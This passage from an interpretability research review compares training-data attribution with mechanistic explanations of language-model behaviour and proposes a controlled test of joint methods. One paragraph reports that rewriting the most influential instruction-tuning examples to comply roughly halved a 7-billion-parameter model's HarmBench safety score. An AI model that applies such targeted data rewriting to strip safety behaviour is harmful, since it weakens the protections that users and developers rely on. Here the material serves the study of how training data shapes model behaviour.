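In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for studying data and mechanism together. Two networks can do equally well on the training set but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. They conclude that standard testing can't provide enough assurance about widely deployed general systems, and that alignment needs a statistical theory connecting structure in the data, structure in the model and generalisation. The parentheses task, where models learned either to check nesting or to count, is a small example of the problem. Still, this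 is a position paper, and several of its authors helped develop the Bayesian methods described earlier. They argue that the connection is worth understanding, which could be true even if today's joint explanations were less reliable than simpler ones.

### How much agreement is worth

If a data-based check and a mechanism-based check give the same answer, that should increase our confidence, but the size of the increase depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 20% of the time. With a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

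$$0.2^2+\rho\times0.2\times0.8.$$

| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

If the two checks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, agreement between them raises confidence only from 80% to 86%. They also disagree half as often as independent checks would, so they give fewer warnings.

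There are good reasons to expect correlated errors. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that attribution to input features, to training data and to model components share core techniques. It presents this as an advantage, because progress on one can help the others and a unified view can overcome shared problems. That seems right for developing methods, but it makes checking one method's results against another's less reliable, since two methods that use the same approximation can fail together.

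ExPLAIND shows how this can happen, because Eichin and colleagues rank examples and weights by adding up the same contributions in different ways. Suppose example A contributes 3 through one weight and 1 through another, while example B contributes 1 and 2. A ranks above B, and the first weight ranks above the second, both by 4 to 3. If a poor gradient estimate turns the 3 into a 1, the totals for A and the first weight both fall to 2. Both rankings reverse, but they remain consistent with each other.

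Using the same checkpoint for both halves of the explanation causes a similar problem, because any peculiarity of that training run affects both. Choosing the mechanism in advance, as Chen and colleagues do, also causes a similar problem. A head that contributes nothing to the behaviour still produces a ranking of texts, as an irrelevant direction does in Concept Influence, and the result will look like a complete explanation.

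A joint explanation also involves more claims, and each can be false. One is that certain data produced a mechanism, and another is that the mechanism causes a behaviour. If each claim is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole explanation is right only 64% of the time. Correlation between the errors helps here, and a correlation of 0.5 raises the figure to 72%. Joining data and mechanism therefore makes an explanation more reliable when they serve as separate checks on one claim. Most joint methods in use instead chain the two claims together, which gives an explanation that covers more but is right less often.

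### The closest comparisons

Few experiments compare the approaches directly. Concept Influence usually identified harmful fine-tuning data better than ordinary influence functions did. In the parentheses experiment, however, one of the joint predictions was right about the model's behaviour but wrong about the internal change behind it.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared influence with an internal direction as ways of selecting training examples. They studied whether four open-weight models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters admit that a question has no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC, they ranked instruction-tuning examples by their estimated effect on this behaviour and took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking. They then retrained each model after deleting those examples, after doubling their weight, and after rewriting their responses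 to decline or to answer, and did the same with random examples.

Deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights didn't help. Rewriting worked in both directions, and it worked much better on the influential examples than on random ones.

Only the deletion result bears on the retraining test, which influence functions failed. Rewriting an example replaces what the model learns from it, so the success of rewriting shows that changing these examples is a good way to teach the model something new. It doesn't show that the model learned its original behaviour from them, and Luo and colleagues separate the two claims.

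They also selected examples by how far their activations lay along a direction for unanswerable questions. This worked about as well as selecting by influence for teaching the models to answer anyway, but much worse for teaching them to decline, probably because the responses in many of those examples already declined, which left little to rewrite. The activation measure found relevant examples but didn't account for how much they could be changed. The main comparison didn't include selecting examples by their influence on the internal direction, so it doesn't test a joint explanation.

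Results for refusing harmful requests, from one 7-billion-weight model, were more mixed. Rewriting influential examples to comply cut the safety score on HarmBench from 0.841 to 0.416, while rewriting random examples cut it to 0.631. On another set of harmful prompts, influential and random examples led to similar scores (0.334 and 0.346). Rewriting the most influential examples to refuse halved the score on XSTest, which here measured how well the model avoided refusing harmless requests, while rewriting random examples barely changed it. Better selection therefore increased this side effect as well as the intended effect.

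Three of this study's four researchers also developed mechanistic data attribution, and in that work deleting influential samples did delay the formation of attention heads. The experiments can't be compared cleanly because they differ in the share of data deleted, the stage of training and other ways. But the results may differ because data affects a single head more predictably than it affects a behaviour that many components produce. If so, a joint explanation could be reliable about where a mechanism came from but unreliable about what the model will do.

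### A test with a known answer

None of these studies scores a data-only, a mechanism-only and a joint account against the same known answer. The design that Sindlinger and colleagues used supplies half of what such a test needs, because it establishes which sentences a behaviour depends on. The other half is a mechanism whose location the experimenter also knows. One could build the test as follows:

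1. Choose a grammatical rule and split the corpus into sentences that show it and sentences that don't. Include decoys that share the wording but not the rule.
2. During training, mask gradients so that the sentences showing the rule can update only a few chosen heads. Afterwards, check that removing either the sentences or the heads removes the behaviour, and that removing other heads doesn't.
3. Have three methods each select the same number of training sentences, with equal compute and without knowing the chosen heads. The data-only method ranks sentences by their influence on the behaviour. The mechanism-only method looks for the responsible heads and ranks sentences by how strongly they activate them. The joint method ranks sentences by their influence on whichever heads it has found.
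4. Remove each selection, retrain with at least ten seeds, and compare the results with what each method predicted, using kinds of sentence that no method saw. Record how often the selections change between seeds, and how many rival explanations each method leaves open.

The baselines should include random selection and BM25, given how well BM25 did on reflexives. Another control should combine two data-only methods, because combining any two methods may improve reliability. The joint method has to outperform this control to show that the mechanistic evidence adds something.

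Repeating the whole procedure for many rules and facts would also measure the correlation between the two methods' errors, for which the table above uses an assumed value. If the data-only and mechanism-only methods were each wrong on 40 of 200 questions, both would be wrong on about 8 questions with independent errors and about 24 with an error correlation of 0.5.

The computing requirements are manageable at this scale. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours, so ten seeds would take roughly 7,300, plus the extra retraining. Masked gradients are a harder problem because they produce an unusually tidy mechanism, which might favour the joint method. Induction heads would make a good second case, since they form without masking and researchers already know how to find them by intervention.
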